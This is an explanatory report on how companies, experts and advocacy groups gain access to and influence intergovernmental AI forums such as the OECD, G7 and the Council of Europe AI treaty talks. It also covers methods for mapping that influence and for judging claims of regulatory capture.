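# Mapping how companies, experts and advocacy groups influence intergovernmental work on AI risk

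## What intergovernmental AI forums are and how companies, experts and advocates enter them

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in several international organisations and recurring meetings. Companies, researchers and advocacy groups take part in nearly all of them by sitting on expert groups, answering consultations and speaking at summits. Scholars and campaigners have mapped this participation, often to learn whether it shapes what governments adopt. Their maps are of little use to a reader who does not know what each forum is, who votes there and how the outsiders got in.

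An intergovernmental forum is a body or recurring meeting in which governments make the decisions, whoever else attends. On AI, these forums mostly produce declarations, principles and AI risk frameworks (texts that set out how to identify, assess or reduce AI risks). Most of these texts are voluntary, but a few bind the states that join them.

### Who decides, and what binds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its Council of member governments adopted a recommendation containing AI principles in May 2019, which a digital policy committee had proposed, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The recommendation has no legal force, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* describes it as a political commitment that adhering governments should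 try to carry out. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) counts all 38 members, ten other states and the European Union (EU) as adherents.

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no permanent staff, so the country that holds the yearly presidency has a large say over the agenda. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, credits Japan, Italy and Canada with putting AI on the agenda from 2016 onwards. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

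Many United Nations (UN) bodies work on AI. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, has passed resolutions on AI and adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The compact set in motion a scientific panel and a series of governmental dialogues (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 that applies to all 194 members. None of these texts is legally binding.

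The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Each member state had one vote in the committee that negotiated its AI treaty, according to the terms of reference in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The treaty, usually called the Framework Convention, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. In October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

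The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved on to Seoul and Paris. The host government runs the preparations, and only governments sign the declarations, which are voluntary. Twenty-eight countries, including China, backed the Bletchley declaration. More than 60 endorsed the 2025 Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

Scholars of international relations call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions and rules with no clear centre or hierarchy. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) apply the term to AI and warn of venue shopping, a common practice in such complexes in which actors steer an issue towards the forum that suits them best. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) counted more than 50 active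 international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system.

### Sorting the initiatives

Lewin Schmitt's two-by-two matrix sorts initiatives by who drives them and by whether they are part of existing institutions or create new ones. Natorski lists it among the early attempts to organize the field.

| | Inside existing institutions | New instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by states | G7, G20, Council of Europe, UN talks on autonomous weapons | Global Partnership on AI, AI Partnership for Defense |
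| Driven by others | UN Secretariat, European Commission, OECD, technical standards bodies | Partnership on AI |

The bottom row, "Others", covers both private bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, which American technology companies founded in 2016, and the permanent staff of international organisations when they act on their own initiative. Schmitt put the OECD there because its staff had acted on their own initiative, and put the Council of Europe in the top row because its member states had ordered the work on AI.

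The OECD's role is open to dispute. Natorski treats its AI principles as a case of deliberate agenda-setting by states, in which South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee, and the chairman steered the debate towards a text that the United States could accept. The claim about the chairman's steering rests on one anonymous interview with a government representative, though the fact that governments adopted the text also suggests that states led the process. The safer course in mapping influence is to record both that OECD staff have some freedom to start and shape work and that member governments decide.

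The forums themselves have also changed. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts that Canada and France promoted, began in 2020. In 2024 it entered an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, so an actor with a seat in each may now hold two seats in what is nearly a single forum.

### Why governments let outsiders in

Governments need outside help because they would probably write bad rules for testing advanced AI models without consulting people who have tested them. Kerry and colleagues note that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few countries and large technology companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models, so the firms hold a good deal of the knowledge about how those models behave. Even the firms' knowledge is incomplete. Kerry and colleagues cite the expert panel that Britain convened on AI safety, which found that developers understand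 little about how their general-purpose models operate, and add that the quality of the models' computer code surprised the people who built them.

Knowledge about harm often comes from people other than engineers. Tallberg and colleagues cite an Australian scheme for detecting mistaken welfare payments, which led to 400,000 wrongly issued debts that the government had to withdraw. They also cite a Dutch algorithm that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty through mistaken demands to repay child benefits. The people who received these demands, and the groups and lawyers who took up their cases, knew things about the failures that engineers could not have learned from the code.

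Kerry and colleagues have a stake in this question. They favour a loose network of forums over a central authority, and they have convened expert roundtables on AI for almost five years. But a central agency would need outside expertise just as much, so a company's name on a list of participants is not a sign of wrongdoing. An allegation of regulatory capture needs much more evidence than a list, because capture means an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

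### The ways in

Most outsiders come in by one of these routes:

- A seat in an expert group. Governments or an organisation's staff choose specialists to give advice or write a first draft. The OECD principles passed through such a group, with members from industry, unions, civil society and universities as well as government nominees. UNESCO's recommendation also began as a draft by an expert advisory group. In both cases governments then took the text over and settled the final version among themselves.
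- A standing advisory committee. The OECD has long had one for business (Business at OECD) and one for unions (the Trade Union Advisory Committee), and a younger council represents civil society on digital policy. A committee like this gives its members a regular channel to officials, whereas a consultation opens once and closes.
- A consultation. Before the treaty negotiations began, the Council of Europe gathered 260 responses on what a legal framework should contain. Some consultations leave less room. The G7 published its Hiroshima guiding principles three working days after the last deadline for comments, and Global Partners Digital doubted that officials could have reviewed the comments properly in that time.
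- An invitation to a summit. The host draws up the guest list. For Bletchley, the British government invited only a handful of civil society organisations; others could hold events on the sidelines, at their own expense. A place in the hall may also come too late to matter. More than 2,000 delegates took part in a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, but the Dutch government had already prepared and negotiated the joint text before it opened.
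- A voluntary pledge. Companies make promises in their own name, and governments may then build on them. The White House obtained commitments from the main developers of AI models in 2023, and these, Kerry and colleagues write, became the basis for the G7 principles and code. A company can in this way help to supply the raw material for an intergovernmental text without ever entering the room.
- A national delegation. A company or campaign group persuades a government, whose diplomats then carry the position into meetings closed to everyone else. Some of this happens in the open, as when the signatories of ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* appealed to the EU and the other parties negotiating the Council of Europe treaty. Much of it consists of private meetings in national capitals, and no international body keeps a record of those.

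Companies can also make direct agreements with an organisation. The Council of Europe (2026) signed a framework for cooperation with Microsoft on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI. This would be a strong tie on a map, but it cannot explain anything in the treaty text, which was finished before the signing.

Natorski concludes from a survey of these forums that states typically consult outsiders but keep agenda-setting, negotiation and implementation to themselves. This describes formal authority well, but it does not cover indirect influence through what diplomats read and whom they talk to before negotiating. Natorski names this influence as a subject for further study.

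### Access, participation, agreement and influence

Tallberg and colleagues proposed four questions for research on companies, campaigners and other non-state actors in AI governance. What do these actors want from the possible governance arrangements? Do the institutions give them formal or informal access? Do the actors use that access, and what determines which ones do? How, and how much, do they influence the rules that governments adopt?

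Studies of other policy fields offer some help with the third question. In those fields, participation has depended on an organisation's money and the political regime of its home country. On the fourth question, Tallberg and colleagues report that scholars disagree. Some hold that non-state actors go to international meetings to lobby for particular rules. Others think these actors go largely to maintain or expand their own resources, in which case a busy delegation may not be trying very hard to change the text.

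Access means being admitted to a process, participation is what an actor does once admitted, and influence is a change in the outcome that would not have happened without the actor's involvement. Comparing what an actor wanted with the final text can show that the two agree, but not that the actor influenced the text. The Council of Europe treaty talks, which ran from 2022 to 2024, show how much an actor's access, participation and influence can differ.

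The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who were "actively involved" in developing the treaty, but they took part only as observers. New observers could join only with the consent of all the member states. The states wrote the text in a drafting group closed to observers and classified its papers, so observer organisations could not ask their own members for comments. Officials told Hoxtell that this saved time and stopped leaks. Natorski, drawing on press reports, attributes the closed drafting to a request by the United States. Advocacy groups protested in a July 2023 letter, published in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*.

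Once admitted as observers, companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM said little, and private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. The advocacy groups worked much harder, often repeating in the plenary what they had already sent in writing to make sure that somebody acknowledged it. A map that measured ties by activity would place the advocacy groups well ahead of the companies.

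The treaty, however, ended up closer to what the companies wanted than to what the advocacy groups wanted. The companies wanted broad principles, a definition of AI in line with the OECD's and no heavy new obligations, and most of the negotiating states wanted much the same. The advocacy groups asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security, but got neither. The treaty applies automatically to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures.

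It is less clear how badly the groups lost. Hoxtell slightly overstates the outcome in describing an exemption for most private-sector activity, because even a state that chooses "other measures" must address the risks from private actors in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to companies, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Two people scoring how well the same advocacy group did on this clause could easily give different scores.

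The companies' satisfaction with the result is weak evidence that they influenced it. The American negotiators, who pressed hardest to keep private firms from being covered automatically, had their own reasons. Congress had not settled its approach to AI, and the Biden administration could not commit to rules for companies that it had no authority to impose. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans. According to Hoxtell, the companies kept quiet because they saw early on that the result would suit them. They may have made their case in Washington beforehand, which the attendance lists from Strasbourg would not show.

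The evidence of influence is better for the advocacy groups, although they did not win their larger demands. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with wording under which exempt national security activities must still respect international law. Officials said in interviews that the groups' arguments had affected negotiating positions and some of the language. Those officials belonged to the side that had shut the groups out of the drafting, and they had some reason to credit them generously afterwards. Still, this is the right kind of evidence because it links specific wording to groups that asked for it and to people with a say in the decision who recall being persuaded. The drafting group's classified papers could strengthen or weaken it by showing whether a government had already proposed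 the same wording.

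## Choosing the actors and labelling the arrows of a conceptual map

A conceptual map is a diagram of actors and their supposed relations, drawn from documents and judgement without calculation. Each actor is a node, and each recorded relation between two actors is a tie, shown as an arrow if it has a direction. Anybody can draw such a map in an afternoon, so it tends to be the first attempt to show who influences a forum. But two people with the same documents can draw very different maps, and a reader who sees only the finished maps cannot tell which to trust.

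The remedy is mostly record-keeping. The mapmaker writes down a rule for every choice and publishes the rules and the evidence with the map. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a good case to practise on because its text is public but the evidence about how it came about is patchy.

### Drawing the map step by step

A map should start with a question that names one decision and one period, such as which outside actors put a position on private companies to the treaty's negotiators between 2022 and 2024. Nobody could finish a map of "who influences AI governance", because every AI company, ministry and newspaper has some claim to a place on it.

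ODI, a British think tank on international development, analysed how Britain's development ministry wrote its 1997 white paper on poverty. It rated four people as highly influential: the ministers Clare Short, Gordon Brown and Tony Blair, and the writer David Batt. It also gave a large role to the OECD's committee of aid donors, whose development targets the ministry had taken up, and a very small one to poor people. Because the analysis covers a single decision, a reader who doubts Batt's rating knows which document to check.

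A map needs a defined period as well as a defined decision. Microsoft's 2026 agreement with the Council of Europe came after the period covered by the treaty map, but on an undated map it would appear next to Microsoft's observer seat and seem to help explain the treaty. The period also has to start early enough. A map of the G7 code of conduct that began with the first G7 draft would miss the companies' earlier promises to the White House.

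The mapmaker next decides which actors to include. Fluxus Landscape, the artist Şerife Wong's map of about 500 actors in AI ethics and governance, has unusually clear rules for this. *AI Ethics & Governance Map Launches*, from CASBS, a behavioural science centre at Stanford University, describes them. The map excludes organisations that promote "AI for good" unless they also work on the harms of AI. It also excludes courses on AI ethics, but includes a programme that teaches AI to underrepresented groups if its mission statement treats education as part of an ethical goal. These rules are debatable, but someone else could apply them and arrive at roughly the same list.

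For the treaty, the rule might be to include any organisation that held an observer seat, sent the negotiators a written position or signed a public appeal to them. This would leave out a company that lobbied only in Washington. Loosening the rule to include any organisation that "may have lobbied" would bring in every large technology company, so it is better to keep the strict rule and list suspected lobbyists separately, without arrows. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, does not regard any of its own maps of data and AI ethics as complete. A list of the actors the mapmaker considered but left out would show readers where the gaps are.

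A conceptual map should show people separately from their employers, though the two are easy to merge. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, describes the backing of one network of campaign groups as "venture capital and OpenAI money". The OpenAI part of the entry is a $25 million gift from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. An arrow from a node called "OpenAI" would not distinguish this gift from a payment by the company. Greg Brockman should have his own node, with a dated link to OpenAI.

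The other mistake is to include only active participants. ODI kept poor people in its analysis although they had hardly any say. A map of AI forums that made this mistake would leave out the families whom the Dutch benefits algorithm harmed, and nobody looking at it would notice that they had no way to take part.

*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, by Mapping AI, a small group building a public database of people and organisations, uses twelve categories. Some describe what an organisation does ("Frontier labs", "Government"), while others describe what it worries about ("AI safety & alignment", "Ethics, bias & rights"). Philanthropic funders appear under "VC & capital", even though "Philanthropies" is a separate category. Because these categories overlap, a node's category, and therefore its colour, depends on who entered it, and a count of nodes per category means little.

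Gage sorts actors by belief instead, into six factions including the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists. She objects that a campaign finance tracker she uses has only two labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which hide the factions behind the money. Her objection is fair, but belief labels go out of date quickly. She warns that positions and relationships shift, and she updates the guide regularly. A map of an intergovernmental forum should put the formal role first: member government, permanent staff, company, trade association, union, advocacy group or research body. Beliefs and funding can go in separate columns, each with a date.

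Defining the arrows is the hardest step. "Influences" is a useless label because it assumes what the map should help establish. A good label is a verb for an action that leaves a trace, with a test for when to use it. The labels below would work for the treaty.

| Label | Draw the arrow when | On the treaty map |
|---|---|---|
| Held a seat in | A list or a reliable account names the actor as a member or observer | Meta, Microsoft and IBM to the negotiating committee |
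| Sent a position to | A dated text went to the forum or its governments | Signatories of the appeal that ARTICLE 19 published, to the EU and the other negotiating parties |
| Met | A register, a diary or both sides confirm the meeting | No arrow: nobody has published records of meetings in national capitals |
| Persuaded, by the official's account | Somebody with a say in the decision recalls it | Advocacy groups to government officials, from Hoxtell's interviews |
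| Supplied wording for | Distinctive wording is in the actor's paper before it is in any official draft | Undecided: the drafting group's papers are classified |

Even an arrow labelled "supplied wording for" does not prove influence, since a government might have written the same sentence anyway. But the labels do distinguish having a seat from persuading an official, which many diagrams would draw with the same grey line. Line thickness also needs a rule. If a thick line stands for many meetings, the key should give the number, because most readers will assume that thickness means power.

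Every arrow then gets a row in a spreadsheet with its sender, receiver, label, dates, source and the passage that supports it. Mapping AI gives contributors a sample entry that shows how easy it is to include an unsupported arrow. The entry is for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and its notes include the claim that the essay "influenced thinking of" Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "and others". The claim may be true, but a reader cannot check it because the entry gives no source or date for it.

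A strict sourcing rule biases the map towards what people do in public. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that 70% of its work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The figure is CeSIA's own, and an advocacy group benefits if people believe it does more than they can see. Still, companies and trade associations presumably write private memos too. The map's key should therefore state that a missing arrow means the mapmaker found no record.

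Last, a second person codes a sample of the evidence. This person should get the documents and the definitions but not the finished map, and the two should count their agreements before they talk. Raw agreement flatters coders when one label is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

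Suppose two coders each label 90% of arrows "sent a position to" and 10% "met". They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the arrows by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. The second coder should also look for arrows that the first one missed, because comparing labels does not show which arrows are missing.

### What a line means on published maps

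Published maps follow these steps unevenly. Gooen (2025), in *Nuanced Models for the Influence of Information*, argues against treating a source of information as either worthless or decisive, and proposes a "voice in the room" chart to show the degrees in between. Casovan and Sentinella (2025), in *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem*, drew a role diagram for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. In May 2026, the news and data service Bloomberg Government launched an interactive AI Influence Map, introduced in *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026). MIT's *AI Governance Map* starts from governance documents and shows who has which role in them.

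| Map | Layout | What a line or position means |
|---|---|---|
| Gooen | A decision in the centre, with the parties around it | Position stands for relative influence, as the mapmaker judges it |
| Casovan and Sentinella | Fifteen types of actor with role labels | A general function, such as "Set rules" or "Inform rules" |
| Mapping AI | A database of people, organisations and publications | Tags in free-text notes link entries for many different reasons |
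| Bloomberg Government | An interactive web of companies, lobbying firms and others | The public announcements give no definition |
| MIT | Documents and the actors in them | Who proposes a document, whom it targets and who enforces it |

Ring charts like Gooen's have a longer history in local campaigning. County Health Rankings' *Sphere of Influence* (2020), a worksheet from an American public health programme, tells users to draw a bull's-eye, put the key decision-maker in the middle and ask who has influence on that person. The innermost ring is for the strongest influences, which could include a neighbour or the teacher of the decision-maker's child. Fellow councillors and well-connected lobbyists might go one ring further out. The chart would help a campaigner decide whom to call first, but it is weak evidence of influence because the mapmaker decides how influential everyone is before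 drawing it.

The bull's-eye also needs a single decision-maker, and an intergovernmental forum rarely has one. If the centre of the treaty map held the states with a vote, the United States would be outside it because it is not a member of the Council of Europe, even though American negotiators pressed hardest on the private-sector clause and got most of what they wanted. The mapmaker would have to draw a separate bull's-eye for each important government or use a layout without rings.

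Gooen suggests using dot size, dot colour and line type to show further information, such as each participant's stance, but leaves whoever draws the chart to decide what each one means. A comment under his post describes an attempt to get Anthropic's model Claude to build an AI policy version as an app. The commenter calls the result "clearly broken", and its lines joined "connected organizations" with no explanation of what connected them.

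Another common design stacks activities in layers, from broad research through policy recommendations and lobbying to lawmaking and enforcement. A line means the output of one layer feeds the next. This helps a newcomer see where a think tank or a standards body fits, but real cases skip layers. For example, the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 went into the G7 texts without passing through any legislature.

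The IAPP diagram names hardly any particular actors, so it avoids errors about them. Casovan and Sentinella list types of actor, such as developers, deployers, regulators, standard setters, civil society and investors, and give each a role. International organisations are one of the fifteen types, with the G7, the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe treaty as examples. The diagram is a good checklist for a mapmaker who has forgotten the firms that audit AI systems, or the suppliers of data and computing power. But the label "Inform rules" doesn't distinguish a company whose text a ministry copied from a group whose letter nobody read.

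Mapping AI collects far more about each actor, including its stance on regulation, when it expects very general AI to arrive and how dangerous it thinks that AI will be. People can submit entries about themselves or others, the team reviews each submission, and AI-assisted research fills in more. The belief scores are weighted averages that count self-submissions more than outside observations. Suppose a company rates its own support for regulation at 4 out of 5 and three outsiders each rate it at 2. With equal weights, the score is 2.5. If the company's own answer counted three times, the score would rise to 3 with no new evidence about its conduct. Giving self-reports extra weight makes sense for private beliefs, such as how soon someone expects a breakthrough, but it is risky for a company's stance on regulation, because companies have reasons to sound more supportive in public than they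 are in private meetings.

The links between entries are even looser. The sample notes tag Anthropic as the company Amodei co-founded, OpenAI as his former employer and Daniela Amodei as his close collaborator, while Anthropic's entry tags OpenAI as a competitor. If the map showed all these tags as identical lines, competitors would look like allies. Mapping AI also has its own purpose for the map, which it describes as the foundation for a coordinated policy agenda ahead of 2028. Its organising principle is how to distribute the benefits of AI. People who hope to build a coalition will naturally look harder for agreement than for conflict. The team is open about its purpose, and the map is still a test version.

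Bloomberg Government's announcements describe its map inconsistently. *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* calls it a "complex and interconnected web of influence". Five days later, *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) presented it as a guide to the "web of connections" and to who is trying to shape the rules. Influence, connections and attempts to shape rules are three different things. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, which is a measure of effort rather than influence. Without a definition of the lines, the map is best used as a list of names to investigate.

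The lines on MIT's map are the easiest to verify, because anyone can open a document and see who proposed it and whom it covers. Its makers find that the documents target developers and deployers nearly equally, and they note that this reflects the view of governments, which proposed most of the documents. The lines leave out everything that happened before a document existed, including the lobbying.

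None of these maps shows how an outside actor influenced a particular intergovernmental text. The two American maps could still help show how an actor influences a national delegation at home, but the mapmaker would have to find separate evidence of how the delegation then influences the text.

### Why capture does not belong on an arrow

Maps of corporate activity often use the word "capture" in their titles or to label their arrows. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply the term "regulatory capture" only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused that harm. This excludes bad laws that companies had nothing to do with, as well as laws that serve the public, even if companies lobbied successfully for them.

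*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes another definition, by the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, in which capture occurs when agencies "consistently adopt regulatory policies" that the regulated companies favour. This definition has no public interest test, but it requires a pattern, so a single treaty clause could not satisfy it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Carney (2026) rejects the word because he thinks big business is the "father" of AI rules and has no need to capture them, though he still considers the result robbery.

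People who use the word "capture" may have opposite fears. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want strict rules, such as licences, that keep newcomers out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Companies also accuse each other of capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, which suit the accuser. A map that uses the word should show whether the alleged result was too much regulation or too little.

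The public interest part of the definition is hard to settle. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The others included innovation, competitiveness, fairness and community empowerment. An official who relaxes a testing rule may serve one of these goals at the expense of another.

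Nobody has shown that the treaty's private-sector clause meets the two-part definition of capture. Whether the clause harms the public depends partly on how each state applies it, and no published evidence shows that company lobbying produced it. An arrow can record that a company paid, met or wrote to somebody. Capture is a judgement about how a decision turned out and why, so it belongs in the text beside the map, where the mapmaker can argue for it.

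### Labels from expert interviews

Wei and colleagues offer a useful set of labels for the arrows. Some mechanisms work directly on policymakers. A company can argue its case, obstruct a procedure, or offer donations or future jobs. It can also shape what officials know and which issues reach them, or benefit from friendships, shared backgrounds and prestige. Other mechanisms are indirect and work on people policymakers listen to, such as academics, think tanks and journalists.

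The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up, was the most common answer, given in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Media capture and cultural capture through status (roughly, officials' deference to prestigious firms) came up in seven each.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often each mechanism occurs. The interviewer showed the experts a table of mechanisms, asked whether anything was missing and then asked which were most relevant to AI policy. The counts therefore partly reflect which items people recognised on a list. Only two of the interviews were with current or former government staff, both from Congress, and the researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. That was a reasonable precaution,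 but it left out the people who know most about what companies do in private. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the paper reports very high agreement between them but gives no figure.

Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debates are still going on. The experts' judgement is almost three years old and predates the record lobbying of 2025, so it can't be cited as a finding about the present.

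The most frequent answers are also hard to draw. Successful agenda-setting may leave no trace, because an issue that a company kept off the agenda appears in no document. Academic capture needs two arrows, one from the company to the researcher and another from the researcher to the policymaker. Wei and colleagues count a company's influence on a researcher as capture only if the researcher then influences policy in a harmful direction. Many maps include the first arrow, for funding, but omit the second.

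### Labels from news coverage

Birhane and colleagues produced a much longer list. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and from these meetings and the existing literature the team drew up 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy has four, including lobbying and political contributions.
- Conflicting involvement has three, among them the revolving door, in which people move between public office and the companies that the office oversees.
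- Market influence also has four, such as setting standards in a consortium that leaves others out.
- Elusion of law has six, including disregard for existing laws and retaliation against whistleblowers.
- Epistemic and discourse influence has ten, from funding research to "hyping technologies".

The team then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Two team members read each article separately and noted the mechanisms they saw and the supporting passages. Before discussing their choices, they agreed on every mechanism in 21 articles, on at least one in another 44, and on none in the remaining 35.

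An exact match is hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article often contains two or three mechanisms, so the figure of 21 is less bad than it sounds. The figure of 35 is more worrying, because it means that in about a third of the articles, two members of the team behind the list could not agree on a single mechanism. Birhane and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, or the agreement on the five broad categories, which was probably higher. Anyone who uses the list for a map would be wise to start with the five categories and split them only where two coders can tell the parts apart.

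The coders resolved their differences by reviewing the evidence together, and they dropped a label if one of them still found the evidence too thin. Some disagreements were oversights, while others came from the definitions. For example, one coder labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing as economic coercion of government, because the article reported it as an attempt to build ties with Berlin. The other coder disagreed, so the team narrowed the definition to explicit threats and removed the label from the partnership. A codebook ought to improve this way, but agreement reached through discussion cannot show that two new coders would find the same 249 instances. To test that, the team would have to give the revised definitions and a fresh set of articles to people who had not taken part in the discussions.

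The choice of articles matters even more than the coding. The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a pool that the experts had collected for their own discussions. The team had deliberately filled this pool with articles about regulation and the capture of public narratives. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results, which the team cut to 683 by source and title, then to 181 by relevance, before drawing its sample.

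Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles (10 of 25) and 3% of the Reuters articles (2 of 75). The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Pooling the two sets would put lobbying in 12% of articles, which would misrepresent both the experts' reading and Reuters' reporting.

The 3% also doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because both percentages measure what gets into print. A news agency at a summit reports speeches and announcements, while lobbying is mostly routine and private and tends to reach the news when an investigative reporter uncovers it. The experts' pool has the opposite bias, since people who study capture share such investigations with each other.

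The Reuters sample also cannot show whether companies outweigh advocacy groups. It kept only articles whose titles contained at least one term from a fixed list. The list included general terms such as "summit" and "regulat*" and the names of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, DeepSeek and Amazon, but no unions or campaign groups.

Some of the definitions are so broad that almost any story qualifies, and only 11 of the 75 Reuters articles contained no mechanism. One mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat industry positions while ignoring or diminishing other approaches. A coder reading one short news story can hardly tell what an official ignored. Elusion of law is among the most frequent categories, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not thereby influenced anyone who writes the law.

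Birhane and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They describe their study as descriptive and interpretive, and state that it does not measure the extent or causes of capture and cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. Yet they ask policymakers to treat the "extent and breadth" of capture as an emergency. The emergency may be real, but other evidence is needed to establish it. The research group's public summary, also titled *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, omits the study's limits. It also describes all 100 articles as coming from around the summits and the AI Act talks, although the team searched those periods only for the Reuters set.

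The list is still useful for suggesting arrows to look for. Roughly ten of the 27 mechanisms, including private meetings, political contributions and ownership stakes, have a sender and a receiver and may be documented. "Playing victim" and "hyping technologies" usually have no particular receiver and would be better as notes on a node. The revolving door can be drawn as an arrow, but it is easy to misread. Birhane and colleagues recount that Cédric O, once France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. His career arrow runs from the government to the company. Any influence that his contacts gave Mistral would run from the company to the government, and that arrow needs separate evidence.

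## Turning membership lists and disclosures into a network

Researchers build a measured network from records made for other purposes, such as an expert group's member list or a company's lobbying report. They usually start with an affiliation network, which links each actor to the groups it belongs to and the events it attends. A short calculation then turns shared memberships into direct ties between actors, and a second gives each actor a score. The calculations are easy to check, but the records are the weak part because a contact that nobody had to report looks the same in the network as no contact.

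### What each kind of record leaves out

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | Who must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member list of an expert group | Who held a seat, and often for which employer | Who turned up and who wrote the draft | Usually nobody; the forum decides whether to publish |
| Summit attendance list | Who got in | Who talked to whom, and everything settled beforehand | Usually nobody; the host decides |
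| Signatories of a letter or pledge | Who endorsed a text in public | Who drafted it, who recruited the others and who refused | Nobody; organisers publish names to be noticed |
| Lobbying register | Money, lobbyists and broad topics | Most of the substance, and in the US the officials contacted | US: lobbyists and their employers above legal thresholds. EU: voluntary, but a condition for some meetings |
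| Meeting log | An official, an organisation, a date and a subject | Informal contact, and meetings with national governments | EU: many European Commission officials, and all members of the European Parliament (MEPs) |
| Grants and donations | Who paid whom, and how much | Money that passes through groups that hide their donors | US private foundations, in their tax returns; companies mostly need not |
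| Job moves | Past and present employers | Whether the person used the old contacts | No general duty; the evidence is in profiles and press releases |

Signatures are the easiest ties to collect and to manufacture. In September 2024, Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", which claimed to represent European businesses. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. A network that tied every signatory to every other would show a broad coalition and hide how many of them had ties to Meta. Anyone who maps signatures should check who organised the letter and record that as a separate tie.

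Meeting logs are better evidence of access, since each entry records that an official met an organisation on a given date. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, along with the minutes, and may meet only organisations on the EU's Transparency Register. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) counts 27,523 such meetings up to late April 2026, nearly half of them with just 500 organisations. MEPs and their assistants must also publish their meetings, but they may meet unregistered lobbyists.

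A new reporting rule can make it look as if behaviour has changed. Early in the European Commission's current term, the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU found 5,813 logged meetings, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous term. But about 1,100 more officials had to report in the current term. Networks built from the two sets of records would show the number of ties more than doubling, without showing how much of the increase came from the wider reporting requirement. Comparing only officials who had to report in both periods avoids this problem.

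The logs also have gaps where companies have close access to the drafting. The Commission holds "reality checks", workshops where it asks invited participants how rules work in practice. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at five of these workshops, held before the Commission proposed changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act; 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object in *By Invitation Only* that the Commission's revision of its consultation rules sets no transparency or registration requirements for such targeted consultations.

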